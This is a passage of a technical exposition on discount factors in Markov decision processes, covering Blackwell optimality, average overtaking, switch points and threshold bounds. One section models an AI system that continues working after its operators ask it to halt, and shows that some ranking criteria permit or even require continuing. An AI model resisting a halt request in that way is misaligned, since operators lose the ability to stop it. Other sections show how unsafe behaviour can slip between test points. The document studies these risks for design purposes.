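| 1 | sell | sell | sell |

### What a decision maker must accept

Jonsson asks which criteria a decision maker could reasonably use without discounting. He starts with five conditions on how to rank reward streams:

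- Raising one reward and lowering none makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards at two dates makes no difference.
- Suppose both streams are cut off at the same date and continued with zeros. If the first is better for every late enough cut-off, then the full first stream is at least as good as the full second one.
- Putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their ranking.
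- Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking.

The gain criterion violates the first condition because an improvement at a single date does not change the gain. Blackwell optimality violates the second because it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …. Overtaking and average overtaking satisfy all five conditions.

Jonsson considers policies that assign a fixed action to each state in a finite MDP. He proves that if a ranking meets the five conditions, any policy that is optimal under it is also average-overtaking-optimal. A decision maker who accepts the conditions can therefore narrow the set of average-overtaking-optimal policies but can't add to it. Narrowing it may leave no optimal policy, as happens with overtaking.

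Two further conditions lead to average overtaking itself. The ranking must compare every pair of streams that such policies can generate, which overtaking does not do. It must also be continuous. If a stream is at least as good as another whenever its first reward is increased, however slightly, it must also be at least as good without the increase. Blackwell optimality is not continuous in the machine example, because it ranks selling as better at any price above ½ but worse at exactly ½.

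Jonsson also derives the same ranking from only three conditions: the first and last of the five, and the compensation principle from Jonsson and Voorneveld. Under this principle, postponing a stream by one step makes it neither better nor worse if the agent receives the stream's long-run average during that step.

For the reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a reward of ½ exactly offsets a one-step delay. Suppose a reward of c offsets a one-step delay. Then two rewards of c offset a two-step delay. The original stream yields 1 + 0 in its first two steps and then starts again from the beginning, so 2c must equal 1.

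The compensation principle also implies that running the machine is worth exactly ½. The machine's rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … have running totals s = 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Delaying s by one step gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and subtracting this delayed stream from s gives the rewards. By the principle, s is as good as ½, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Subtracting the same delayed stream from that leaves ½, 0, 0, …, so the machine's rewards are as good as ½ now and nothing afterward.

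Someone who favours overtaking can object to the first step. The argument shows that if any payment offsets the delay, it must be ½, but overtaking implies that no payment does. Both of Jonsson's arguments therefore need a premise that rules out incomparable plans, either by requiring comparisons directly or by assuming that some payment offsets the delay. This is a modest requirement for an agent that has to act, but it goes beyond the idea that all dates count equally.

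The demand can't extend to every infinite stream. Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that meets the first two conditions and compares all streams of 0s and 1s. Jonsson and Voorneveld give a stream with ever longer blocks of 0s and 1s, whose running average swings between ½ and 1 forever. Their criterion doesn't settle whether a payment of 0.8 makes up for delaying that stream by one step. Jonsson's theorems cover only policies with a fixed action in each state, though the forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* welcomes his result as a way to compare infinite futures. An agent that keeps changing its rule on a schedule can produce streams like Jonsson and Voorneveld's even in a finite MDP.

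### Ties and incomparable plans in safety

Suppose running the machine represents an AI system continuing to work after its operators ask it to halt, and the sale price is its reward for halting. If that reward is ½, no overtaking-optimal policy exists. If the designer requires only a policy that no other policy overtakes, both halting and continuing are acceptable. Average overtaking also permits both, while Blackwell optimality requires the system to continue.

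A tie between two policies is much easier to fix than a failure to compare them. Under average overtaking, raising the reward for halting from 0.5 to 0.501 makes halting the only optimal choice. Halting is then also Blackwell-optimal, though a discounted agent halts only if γ exceeds about 0.996, an effective horizon of roughly 250 steps. Under overtaking, the extra 0.001 changes nothing, and the designer would have to raise the reward to 1.

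An agent can also end up with a worse outcome by switching between incomparable plans. Carrying on is incomparable with halting for 0.6 and with halting for 0.4. An agent that refuses only plans that its current plan overtakes could therefore switch from halting for 0.6 to carrying on, and then from carrying on to halting for 0.4.

All these differences disappear when one plan has a higher gain than the other. Any ranking that meets Jonsson's first five conditions must place the stream with the higher long-run average first, however large its early losses. The spill at the chemical plant is therefore the better choice under every such ranking. A designer who finds that trade unacceptable has to discount future rewards, change the reward function, forbid the spill or give up one of the five conditions.

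## How often can the best policy change as the discount factor rises?

A designer who discounts must still pick a discount factor, and each choice may lead to a different policy. In the hazard example, the best policy changes once, at γ = 1/(1+p). In the fork that Samiei and colleagues describe, the best direction changes twice. The best policy in a finite MDP can change many more times, but only finitely many, so it stops changing once the discount factor is close enough to 1.

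### Why there are finitely many switch points

The argument goes back to Blackwell's 1962 paper, and Grand-Clément and Petrik set it out in steps. Start with one fixed policy in an MDP with n states. Write v for the list of its values from each state, r for the list of its expected rewards and P for the table of its transition probabilities. The value now is the reward now plus γ times the expected value one step later, so

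v = r + γPv, or (I − γP)v = r,

where I is the identity matrix. These are n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such equations, gives each unknown as one determinant divided by another. A determinant only adds, subtracts and multiplies the entries of a matrix, and γ enters them at most as a multiple. Each value is therefore one polynomial in γ divided by another.

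Now take two policies and subtract their values from the same state. The difference is again a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots unless it is zero everywhere. Two policies therefore tie either at every discount factor or at finitely many. In the hazard example with p = 0.01, the safe policy's value minus the risky policy's is

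(1.01γ − 1) / [(1−γ)(1−0.99γ)].

The numerator has one root, at γ = 1/1.01, which is the switch point.

At every discount factor, some policy that assigns a fixed action to each state is optimal, so we need to compare only these policies. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 59,049 of them and about 1.7 billion pairs. Each pair has finitely many crossings from each state, so there are finitely many crossings between 0 and 1. Between two neighbouring crossings, no pair of policies changes order from any state, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. Pitera and Stettner (2026) describe this in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* as a split of the discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

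It follows that Blackwell-optimal policies exist. Policies' values cross at only finitely many discount factors below 1, so one of these crossing points is the largest. If a policy is optimal at some γ between that point and 1, no other policy's value crosses its value between γ and 1. The policy therefore stays optimal for every discount factor in that range, which is the definition of Blackwell optimality.

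The same reasoning limits how often the better of two given policies can change. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit of 2n − 1 crossings for γ above 0, slightly improving on a bound by Lippman. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that differ in a single state using a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so such a pair can switch at most n − 1 times. The hazard example has two states, alive and ruined, so it can have at most one switch, which it does. The last switch point of any finite MDP is a crossing between two policies that differ in a single state, which helps bound how close to 1 that point can be.

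### Agents for which the argument fails

The proof needs fixed transition probabilities. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) study agents that don't know these probabilities and prepare for the worst ones in a set they consider possible. The paper's example has two actions, each with its own set of possible probabilities, and the sets have curved boundaries that cross infinitely often. As γ rises towards 1, the worst case for each action moves along the boundary of its set, and the better action changes at every crossing, so there is no last switch point and no Blackwell-optimal policy.

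Endless switching requires a rather contrived set. If the sets have flat sides and finitely many corners, the worst case eventually settles at one corner and the switching stops. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that even when the switching never stops, one fixed policy comes as close as desired to the best value per step once γ is high enough. The switches therefore affect the agent's score less and less, although they could still matter to anyone affected by its actions.

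The last part of the proof also requires a finite number of policies, but a risk-sensitive agent may have to choose from infinitely many. Pitera and Stettner consider such an agent, which scores a gamble by an exponential formula instead of by its expected total. When it discounts, its best action in a given state may depend on how many steps have passed, and there are infinitely many policies of this kind. A weaker result holds if every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. When γ is high enough, the rule for choosing actions at step 10 of the discounted plan, for example, gives the best risk-sensitive long-run average if the agent uses it at every step. The same is true of the rule for any other step, though the necessary γ may be different.

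### A best action that loses its place and regains it

Finiteness leaves open what happens before the last switch point. An action that is best at a low discount factor can stop being best and later become best again. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this with an agent that makes one choice among three actions:

- Action 1 pays 1 at once.
- Action 2 pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
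- Action 3 pays nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

After that, every reward is 0.

| Discount factor | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | action 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | tie of 1 and 2 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | action 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | tie of 1 and 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | action 1 |
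| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | tie of 1 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | action 1 |

The value of action 1 minus that of action 2 is 1 − 6γ + 8γ² = (1 − 2γ)(1 − 4γ). This is negative only when γ is between ¼ and ½, so action 2 is better only in that range. As in the fork, only agents with intermediate discount factors go for the gain despite the larger loss that follows.

Action 3's value falls short of action 1's by (1 − 4γ/3)², which is zero at γ = ¾ and positive everywhere else. Action 1 is optimal at every discount factor from ½ up, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. Yet the Blackwell threshold is ¾, because at exactly ¾ action 3 is also optimal and an algorithm could return it instead. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier papers often confused these two kinds of threshold. A policy can be optimal from ½ up without being the one an algorithm returns at some γ above ½.

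### Any pattern of alternation is possible

The best policy can change more often than it does in this example. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any choice of an even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with just two policies whose ranking reverses at exactly those points. Each policy is the only optimal one on every second interval between them.

The construction is simple. Action 1 pays 1 and ends the task. Action 2 commits the agent to a fixed sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, which is worth r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. The designer of the example is free to choose the rewards, and so can make this polynomial pass through any chosen points. To get switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, let action 2 be worth

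1 − 0.1 × (1 − γ/0.2)(1 − γ/0.4)(1 − γ/0.6)(1 − γ/0.8).

At each of the four points one bracket is zero, so action 2 is worth 1 and ties with action 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives rewards of roughly 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. Action 1 is best when the discount factor is below 0.2, action 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, action 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, action 2 from 0.6 to 0.8, and action 1 above 0.8.

An agent that behaves safely at two discount factors may behave unsafely between them. Suppose action 1 is the safe one. A tester who tries γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 will see safe behaviour each time, though the agent would take the unsafe action at 0.3 and 0.7. A finer grid of tests doesn't remove the problem, because under the theorem the unsafe intervals can fall between any finite set of test points.

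The gaps in this example are small (at γ = 0.3, action 2 is worth 1.004 against 1), but replacing the 0.1 in the formula with 100 makes every gap a thousand times larger without moving the switch points. The number of states puts a firmer limit on the number of switches. This construction has two fewer switches than states, so an example with four switch points needs six states. That is one switch fewer than the maximum that Allamigeon and colleagues allow for two policies that differ in one state.

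A designer who knows the model can use the symbolic method of Hordijk and colleagues instead of relying on tests. The method covers every discount factor, so it would find an unsafe interval however narrow. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that this version of the method came with no guarantee on its running time. If nobody can write down the system's model, the tester can only check a grid of discount factors.

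### Which environments allow a switch at all

All these examples use specially chosen rewards. In the December 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues show what the map of an environment must look like for at least one reward function to produce a switch. Their result covers deterministic environments, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and rewards that depend only on the state.

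Their condition concerns a starting state and three others, which we can draw as

A ← start → B → C

The best action at the start changes with γ for some reward function exactly when the map contains states that meet these requirements:

- The start leads in one step to both A and B.
- B leads in one step to C, and A does not.
- Either the start does not lead directly to C, or A leads neither to itself nor to B.

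C may be the same state as A or B.

Suppose the agent can also stay forever at A, B or C once it gets there, and that the reward per step is 1 at A, 0 at B and 2 at C. Going to A is worth γ/(1−γ) and going to C by way of B is worth 2γ²/(1−γ), so the agent goes to C when γ is above ½. With a direct path from the start to C, the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there, so it goes straight to the one with the highest reward. This plan is optimal at every discount factor for any reward function, so raising the discount factor never changes the best policy.

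The last requirement also covers rewards that the agent can't keep collecting. Suppose the start leads directly to A, B and C, and B leads to C. A and C lead only to a dead end that pays nothing. If A pays 1, B pays 0.99 and C pays 0.9, then going to A is worth 1 and going to B and then C is worth 0.99 + 0.9γ. The best policy therefore switches from A to B as soon as γ exceeds about 0.011.

In both cases the map lets an agent accept less now for more later. Turner and colleagues think this condition is so easy to meet that the vast majority of deterministic environments allow a switch. A designer can therefore seldom rule out switches from the map alone. The best policy for a particular reward function may still never switch, and the result doesn't settle whether the patient choice is safer. Turner and colleagues use it as a step towards theorems about whether far-sighted agents seek power.

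### When more patience always pushes the same way

Under some conditions, if a longer horizon makes an agent more careful, an even longer one will make it more careful still, but people often reason as if this were always true. One of these conditions concerns the order of gains and losses. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the values of two policies can cross no more times than the difference between their expected rewards changes sign from step to step. This follows from Descartes' rule of signs, a result in algebra.

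In the hazard example with p = 0.01, the risky policy's expected reward per step starts at 2 and drops below the safe policy's reward of 1 after 69 steps. The difference between the two policies' expected rewards changes sign once, so the best policy can switch only once as the discount factor rises. In the example where the best policy switches at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the difference changes sign four times.

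Economists have studied another condition, the freedom to quit. Arrow and Levhari (1969) considered a project whose gains and losses are known in advance and whose owner can abandon it at any time at no cost. They proved that a more patient owner keeps the project going at least as long and values it at least as highly. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) extends this result to uncertain gains and losses, including those the owner learns about along the way. The extended result also allows a payment when the project ends, as long as it is never negative.

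Suppose a project pays 2, then −3, then 4. The owner can collect the 2 and quit, or accept the loss to reach the 4. Continuing adds −3γ + 4γ², which is positive when the discount factor γ is above ¾. The owner therefore quits after one step when γ is below ¾ and stays to the end when it is above.

The general proof uses the same trade-off. If an impatient owner chooses to continue, the remaining stream must be worth at least zero to that owner at every later date before the planned end, because otherwise the owner would plan to quit at that date. Later gains therefore always make up for earlier losses. A more patient owner gives those gains relatively more weight, so the remaining stream is worth at least zero to that owner too.

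Now suppose the owner of the same project can't quit partway and must either refuse it or stay for exactly two steps. The project is then worth 2 − 3γ, so an owner with γ below ⅔ accepts it, while a more patient owner refuses it and therefore stops earlier.

This also explains the reversal among Grand-Clément and Petrik's three actions. Action 2 pays 6 and then −8, and the agent can't leave before the −8. If it could, it would leave after collecting the 6, and action 2 would be worth 6γ. The agent would then choose action 1 when γ is below ⅙ and action 2 at every higher discount factor, so it wouldn't switch back to action 1 at ½.

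Sen (1975) pointed out that the result can fail when stopping has bad consequences, such as the environmental damage that some investments leave behind. Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, give the example of a chore that gets worse the longer one puts it off. Suppose its cost grows by 5 per cent per step, and the deadline is 50 steps away. Each step of delay multiplies the discounted cost by 1.05γ, so an agent with γ = 0.9 waits until the deadline, when the chore costs more than 11 times as much, while an agent with γ = 0.99 does it immediately. The best policy changes at γ = 1/1.05, which is an effective horizon of 21 steps.

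Ruin in the hazard example is similar. The agent can stop taking the risky action at any time but can't undo the ruin, so a patient agent never starts. By contrast, Quah and Strulovici show that a more patient agent experiments for longer when it is trying unrelated options with unknown payoffs and can return to a safe one at any time. Patience has the opposite effect here because the agent can escape a bad result.

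When an agent controls more than when to stop, a more patient agent still values the project at least as highly, provided that ending it never carries a penalty. When the future depends only on the current state, the more patient agent is also willing to continue in at least as many states. But it may reach the stopping point sooner. In an example by Quah and Strulovici, an agent travels along a line at one of two speeds. The first stretch gives a small reward at low speed and a small loss at high speed, the second gives a large reward, and everything beyond it brings heavy losses. Every agent stops at the end of the second stretch, but a patient agent takes the first stretch at high speed to reach the large reward, so it stops earlier.

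The simple result can still hold for problems in which a single number, such as a stock of capital, describes the state and more of it always means more reward. If stopping brings no payment and some technical conditions hold, a more patient agent keeps the stock at least as high at every date and stops no earlier than a less patient one.

### Close to a switch point

The best achievable value changes continuously with γ, even at a switch point, because it is the highest of finitely many policy values, each of which changes smoothly with γ. Turner and colleagues show that every policy that is optimal just below or just above a switch point is also optimal at the point itself.

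Behaviour changes abruptly as the discount factor rises. The owner of the project that pays 2, −3 and 4 switches from quitting after one step to staying for three, and doesn't quit after two at any discount factor. In the hazard example with p = 0.01, the agent switches from taking the risk at every step to never taking it, even though both policies are worth 101 at the switch point.

An exact tie is unlikely at a discount factor chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution, any given γ has zero probability of being a switch point. Near-ties are much more common, and they matter because practical algorithms usually find policies that are only approximately optimal. In the hazard example, an algorithm that guarantees at least 90 per cent of the best value may return either the safe or the risky policy at any effective horizon from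 81 to 123 steps. If it guarantees 99 per cent, the range is 99 to 103 steps.

Outside that range, the 90 per cent guarantee excludes one of the two pure policies but still permits mixtures. At an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, an agent that takes the risky action at random in one step out of 80 gets a value of about 900, compared with 1,000 for always playing safe, which satisfies the guarantee. Its chance of ruin within 1,000 steps is about 12 per cent.

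## How close to 1 must the discount factor be before the policy settles?

The optimal policy stops changing once the discount factor γ passes the Blackwell threshold, the smallest value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Solving the discounted problem exactly with any γ above this threshold gives a policy that is also optimal for every longer horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik, who introduced the threshold, distinguish it from the point after which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example with three actions, the threshold is ¾ and the other point is ½. Dewanto and Gallagher write γ_Bw for the lower value, while other authors use almost the same symbol for the higher one.

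### A nearby reward that distracts from a better one

The threshold can be as close to 1 as one likes, even in a very simple environment. Denis considers an agent that can stay where it is and collect a reward of r per step forever, or walk D steps without reward to a place that pays a larger reward R per step. Staying is worth r/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^D × R/(1−γ). The agent therefore walks when γ^D is greater than r/R, and the switch point is

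γ = (r/R)^(1/D).

| Distance D | Switch point if r is half of R | Effective horizon | Effective horizon if r is 99% of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 15 | 995 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 | 9,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,443 | 99,500 |

The required horizon grows in proportion to the distance to R, and also as the two rewards get closer in size. No fixed discount factor is farsighted enough for every environment. At γ = 0.99, an agent 1,000 steps from R will stay for any r above about R/23,000.

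Denis proves that a designer who knows D, r and R can choose a high enough γ, but that knowing only two is not enough. Whatever γ the designer picks, there is an environment that fits the two known values and in which the optimal policy at that γ is not even gain optimal. For example, if the designer knows D and R, r may be only slightly smaller than R.

A discount factor below the threshold can still lose little reward. The agent stays only if r is at least γ^D × R, so it loses at most (1−γ^D) × R per step, which is at most R × D divided by the effective horizon. With an effective horizon of 100D, the loss is at most 1 per cent of R. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) cites a similar general result for environments where the agent can always get back to the states that matter in the long run. If getting back takes at most H steps on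 average, an effective horizon of about H/ε brings the average reward within about ε of the best.

This guarantee fails when ruin is permanent. In the hazard example, an agent with a discount factor just below the switch point ends up with a long-run average reward of 0 instead of 1, however long its horizon.

Setting γ just above the threshold may not help a learning agent either. Denis ran an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy on a small problem of this type, with a threshold of about 0.847. With γ less than a ten-billionth above the threshold, all five runs learned to take the nearby reward, after about 26 billion samples each. The two policies' values differed by only about 0.0005, while the algorithm's permitted error was 0.05. At γ = 0.85, the difference was about 0.0025 and all five runs learned to take the distant reward. The permitted error in those runs was 0.1, so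 the guarantee alone didn't ensure that result.

In a well-known failure, a system that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing the race. OpenAI blamed a faulty reward function, but Denis suggests that a discount factor that was too low could have had the same effect. This explanation works only if finishing the race would have yielded more reward in the long run. If circling yields more reward per step, a longer horizon makes it more attractive.

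### An upper bound from the spacing of roots

Limiting the size of the problem also limits how close to 1 the threshold can be. In the distracting-reward problem, if r and R are whole numbers up to 10 and there are at most 101 states, then r is at most nine-tenths of R and D is at most 100, so a discount factor of 0.999 is always high enough. General bounds similarly depend on the number of states n, a limit on the size of the rewards, and a common denominator for the transition probabilities.

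Grand-Clément and Petrik found the first general bound for MDPs in 2023. The last point where two policies' values cross is a root of a polynomial in γ, and they show that this polynomial can be written so that it also has a root at exactly 1. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing must be at least some minimum distance below 1.

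The hazard example with p = 0.01 shows why whole numbers matter. The two policies tie when 101γ − 100 = 0, so the crossing is at 100/101. Any equation of the form aγ = b, with whole numbers a and b, has a solution that is either at least 1/a below 1 or not below 1 at all. Polynomials of higher degree obey a similar rule, but the minimum distance is much smaller. The resulting bound is

threshold < 1 − 1/[2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N], where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n × r∞ × m^(2n) × 4^n.

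Here m is the common denominator of all the probabilities and rewards, and r∞ is the largest numerator of any reward. With two states, r∞ = 1 and m = 10, we get N = 3 and L = 640,000, so the threshold is below about 1 − 4×10⁻²⁰. This value corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2.5×10¹⁹ steps, or nearly 800 billion years at one step per second. The bound covers both deterministic and stochastic MDPs.

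Allamigeon and colleagues later improved greatly on this. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, so the question becomes how close to 0 a root can be.

If every coefficient is a whole number with absolute value at most H, then every positive root is at least 1/(2H). If the constant term is zero, we can divide the polynomial by ρ until it isn't, so we can assume its absolute value is at least 1. When ρ is positive but below 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in absolute value, so they can't cancel the constant term.

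Suppose the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and M is the common denominator of the probabilities. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the policy has settled once the effective horizon exceeds

1 + 4W × M^(n−1) × C(n+1, k),

where k is (n+1)/2 rounded down and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For the same two-state problems as before, W = 1 and M = 10, and the formula gives 1 + 4 × 10 × 3 = 121 steps. The threshold is therefore at most about 0.992. This bound also covers both stochastic and deterministic MDPs, with M = 1 for the deterministic ones, and it extends to games in which each state belongs to one of two opponents.

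### Chance makes the worst cases far worse

The sharper bound still grows exponentially with the number of states. This growth is unavoidable for stochastic MDPs in general, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct some that need such long horizons. Their construction extends the hazard example. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky action gives 2. With probability 1/M, the risky action moves the agent to the first in a row of intermediate states, each with a reward of 1. From each of these, the agent moves one state closer to ruin with probability 1/M and otherwise returns to the start. Ruin therefore takes n − 1 unlucky draws in a row.

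The agent chooses the safe policy only if its effective horizon exceeds roughly M^(n−1) steps. With ten states (n = 10) and M = 10, this is about a billion steps, while the upper bound is about 1.8×10¹². With two states, the construction is the hazard example. The risky policy isn't gain-optimal, so requiring only gain optimality instead of Blackwell optimality wouldn't lower the threshold here.

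In deterministic MDPs, the optimal policy settles at a much shorter effective horizon, though γ may still need to be close to 1. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or go round a loop of nine states, with a reward of −1 at each of the first four steps and 1 at each of the next five. The rewards add up to 1 per round, but the negative ones come first, so the agent enters the loop only if γ is above about 0.951. Allamigeon and colleagues use loops with more intricate patterns of rewards to push the threshold closer to 1. If W stays fixed, the effective horizon in their deterministic examples grows at least as fast as exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), where c is a positive constant.

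The paper's upper bound for deterministic MDPs grows like exp(c√n log n), with a different constant c. Nobody has closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The paper's introduction states the upper bound without restricting it to deterministic MDPs, but it can't hold for all MDPs, because M^(n−1) exceeds it for large enough n whenever M is at least 2.

The weaker criteria have their own thresholds. For example, the gain threshold is the discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is gain-optimal. The table gives effective horizons that are always long enough when W = 1.

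| MDPs covered | Criterion | Formula | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Gain | 1 + 4W × C(n+1, 3) | 661 | 670,000 |
| Deterministic | Bias | 1 + 4W × C(n+1, 4) | 1,321 | 16 million |
| Deterministic | Blackwell | 1 + 4W × C(n+1, k) | 1,849 | 8×10²⁹ |
| Stochastic, M = 10 | Blackwell | 1 + 4W × M^(n−1) × C(n+1, k) | 1.8×10¹² | 8×10¹²⁸ |

A designer who wants only the best long-run average can therefore use a fairly modest horizon for deterministic problems, but for stochastic ones, the bounds for gain and bias contain the same factor M^(n−1) as the Blackwell bound. Allamigeon and colleagues show that in deterministic MDPs with fixed W, a policy is Blackwell-optimal if it passes Veinott's tests up to a level proportional to √n. In general, a policy may have to pass them up to level n − 2.

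These are all worst-case figures. The common denominator M is often large in practice, such as when someone estimates the probabilities from observed frequencies. With 20 states and 1,000 observations of each action in each state, M^(n−1) is 10⁵⁷, though the actual threshold may be no higher than 0.99.

### When the discount factor is too close to 1

Because computers round numbers, setting γ extremely close to 1 is not a safe way to exceed an unknown threshold, though it would be with exact arithmetic. The usual 64-bit format rounds 1 − 4×10⁻²⁰ to exactly 1, and at γ = 1 discounted values generally don't exist.

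Trouble starts well before that. Compare the reward streams

2, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 2, 1, 1, …

The two streams have the same gain and bias, but the first is worth exactly 1−γ more at every discount factor γ below 1. At γ = 0.999 the values are 1,001 and 1,000.999, which a computer can easily tell apart. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ both values are about a billion and differ by a billionth. Detecting that difference takes about 18 digits, but double precision keeps only about 16, so the computed values are equal.

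Dewanto and Gallagher call it a paradox that a γ very close to 1 estimates gain or bias so accurately that the agent ends up optimising only those. They conclude that γ should be high enough for Blackwell optimality but below a practical ceiling, which depends on the computation. If the γ needed for Blackwell optimality is above that ceiling, no value meets both conditions.

Exact arithmetic avoids the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that even their very high γ takes only a moderate number of digits to write down, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. Learning from experience takes much longer. Allamigeon and colleagues mention methods whose running time grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so a horizon ten times as long takes a thousand times as long to run.

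### Where the policy never settles

In an infinite state space, there may be no threshold. An example is the one-off reward that grows with waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, where the state records how often the agent has waited. The optimal number of waits rises by one at γ = 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, 24/25 and so on, so the agent waits twice at γ = 0.9 and 30 times at γ = 0.999. These switch points get ever closer to 1 without reaching it, so no policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Pitera and Stettner note that such counterexamples exist even with countably many states, unless one adds conditions on how thoroughly the process mixes its states.

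Partial observation can cause the same failure with only a few hidden states. Suppose one of two boxes contains a reward of 1 and the agent has a single guess. Before guessing, it can repeat a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. One test makes it 80 per cent sure and two agreeing tests make it 94 per cent sure, but no finite number makes it certain. A more patient agent keeps testing until it is surer, so as the discount factor approaches 1, any fixed stopping rule becomes worse than a stricter one. The proof for finite MDPs doesn't apply because the agent chooses actions based on its beliefs, and infinitely many beliefs are possible.

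Agents that prepare for the worst transition probabilities in a set may also keep switching policies forever as the discount factor approaches 1, if the set has curved boundaries. Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 bound still applies if each state-action pair has its own set with finitely many corners and the probabilities at those corners are fractions with a common denominator.

The policies of risk-sensitive agents settle only in a weaker sense. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) gives an example in which the best discounted plan follows one rule for some steps, then switches permanently to another. It switches because discounting shrinks later gambles, and the agent is almost neutral towards small risks. As γ rises, the switch comes later, so the action at any given step eventually settles but the whole plan never does.

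### What a test at one discount factor can certify

If every optimal policy is safe at some γ above an upper bound on the Blackwell threshold, every optimal policy is also safe at all higher discount factors, because the set of optimal policies stays the same. For two-state problems with W = 1 and M = 10, testing at γ = 0.992 is enough. The test must cover every optimal policy, since an algorithm could return any of them. The result doesn't extend to policies that are only approximately optimal.

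Below the bound, a test at one discount factor does not by itself show which policy is optimal at nearby ones, because two policies can alternate over any chosen set of intervals. A tester who knows the model can work out how far the result extends. Allamigeon and colleagues, building on Veinott, show that a policy is optimal at a given γ exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. With ten states and three actions in each, that means checking 20 changes instead of 59,048 rival policies. Each change gives a polynomial in γ of degree at most 9, and the change can start or stop being an improvement only at a root of that polynomial. A policy that is optimal at the tested γ therefore stays optimal at least as far as the nearest root on either side. In the hazard example with p = 0.01, the only root is at about 0.990, so a test at 0.995 shows that the safe policy is optimal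 for every discount factor between that root and 1.

Without a model, the tester can only observe the agent's behaviour. An agent with γ = 0.99 that stays beside a small reward behaves the same whether a reward twice as large lies 1,000 steps away or doesn't exist. If the larger reward does exist, an agent with γ = 0.9995 will leave to get it.

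## What changes when the agent has a fixed end date?

A discounted agent with no end date faces the same future from a given state at step 1,000 as at step 1, so it can follow one rule throughout. Many real tasks, however, stop at a deadline or after a set number of steps. An agent that counts its rewards in full until a known end date has less future reward to lose as that date approaches, so its best action in a given state can change even when only the time remaining has changed.

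### Working backwards from the last step

The standard way to find the best plan is backward induction. With one step left, nothing follows, so the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This gives the value of every state with one step left. With two steps left, the agent adds each action's immediate reward to the expected value of the state it leads to, which is now known, and takes the best total. It carries on like this back to the start. If W_k(s) is the best expected total from state s with k steps left, then

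W_k(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) W_{k−1}(s′)],

where W₀ is whatever the agent receives for finishing in each state, usually 0.

With a fixed end date, the policy needs an action for every combination of state and steps left. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the problem is still an ordinary MDP if the state includes the time, but the agent must be able to observe it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares two learning agents that try to reach a goal before time runs out. The agent that can't observe the remaining time always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. The agent that can observe it learns to stay where it is then.

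### Careful for 931 steps, reckless for 69

Suppose the hazard example, with its 1 per cent chance of ruin per risky step, lasts 1,000 steps and the agent doesn't discount. Let W_{k−1} be the value still to come after the current step if the agent avoids ruin. With k steps left, the safe action is worth 1 + W_{k−1} and the risky action is worth 2 + 0.99 × W_{k−1}. The risky action is better exactly when 0.01 × W_{k−1} is less than 1, which means W_{k−1} is below 100.

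At the last step the value still to come is 0, so the agent takes the risk. Working backwards, as long as it takes the risk at every remaining step,

W_k = 2 + 0.99 × W_{k−1}, which gives W_k = 200 × (1 − 0.99^k).

The value still to come when k steps remain after the current one, Wₖ, is 99.0 for k = 68 and 100.03 for k = 69. The agent takes the risk only when this value is below 100, so it takes the risk with 69 steps left, counting the current one, and plays safe with 70. It also plays safe at every earlier step, because the value still to come is higher there. On a 1,000-step task, it therefore plays safe for the first 931 steps and takes the risk during the last 69.

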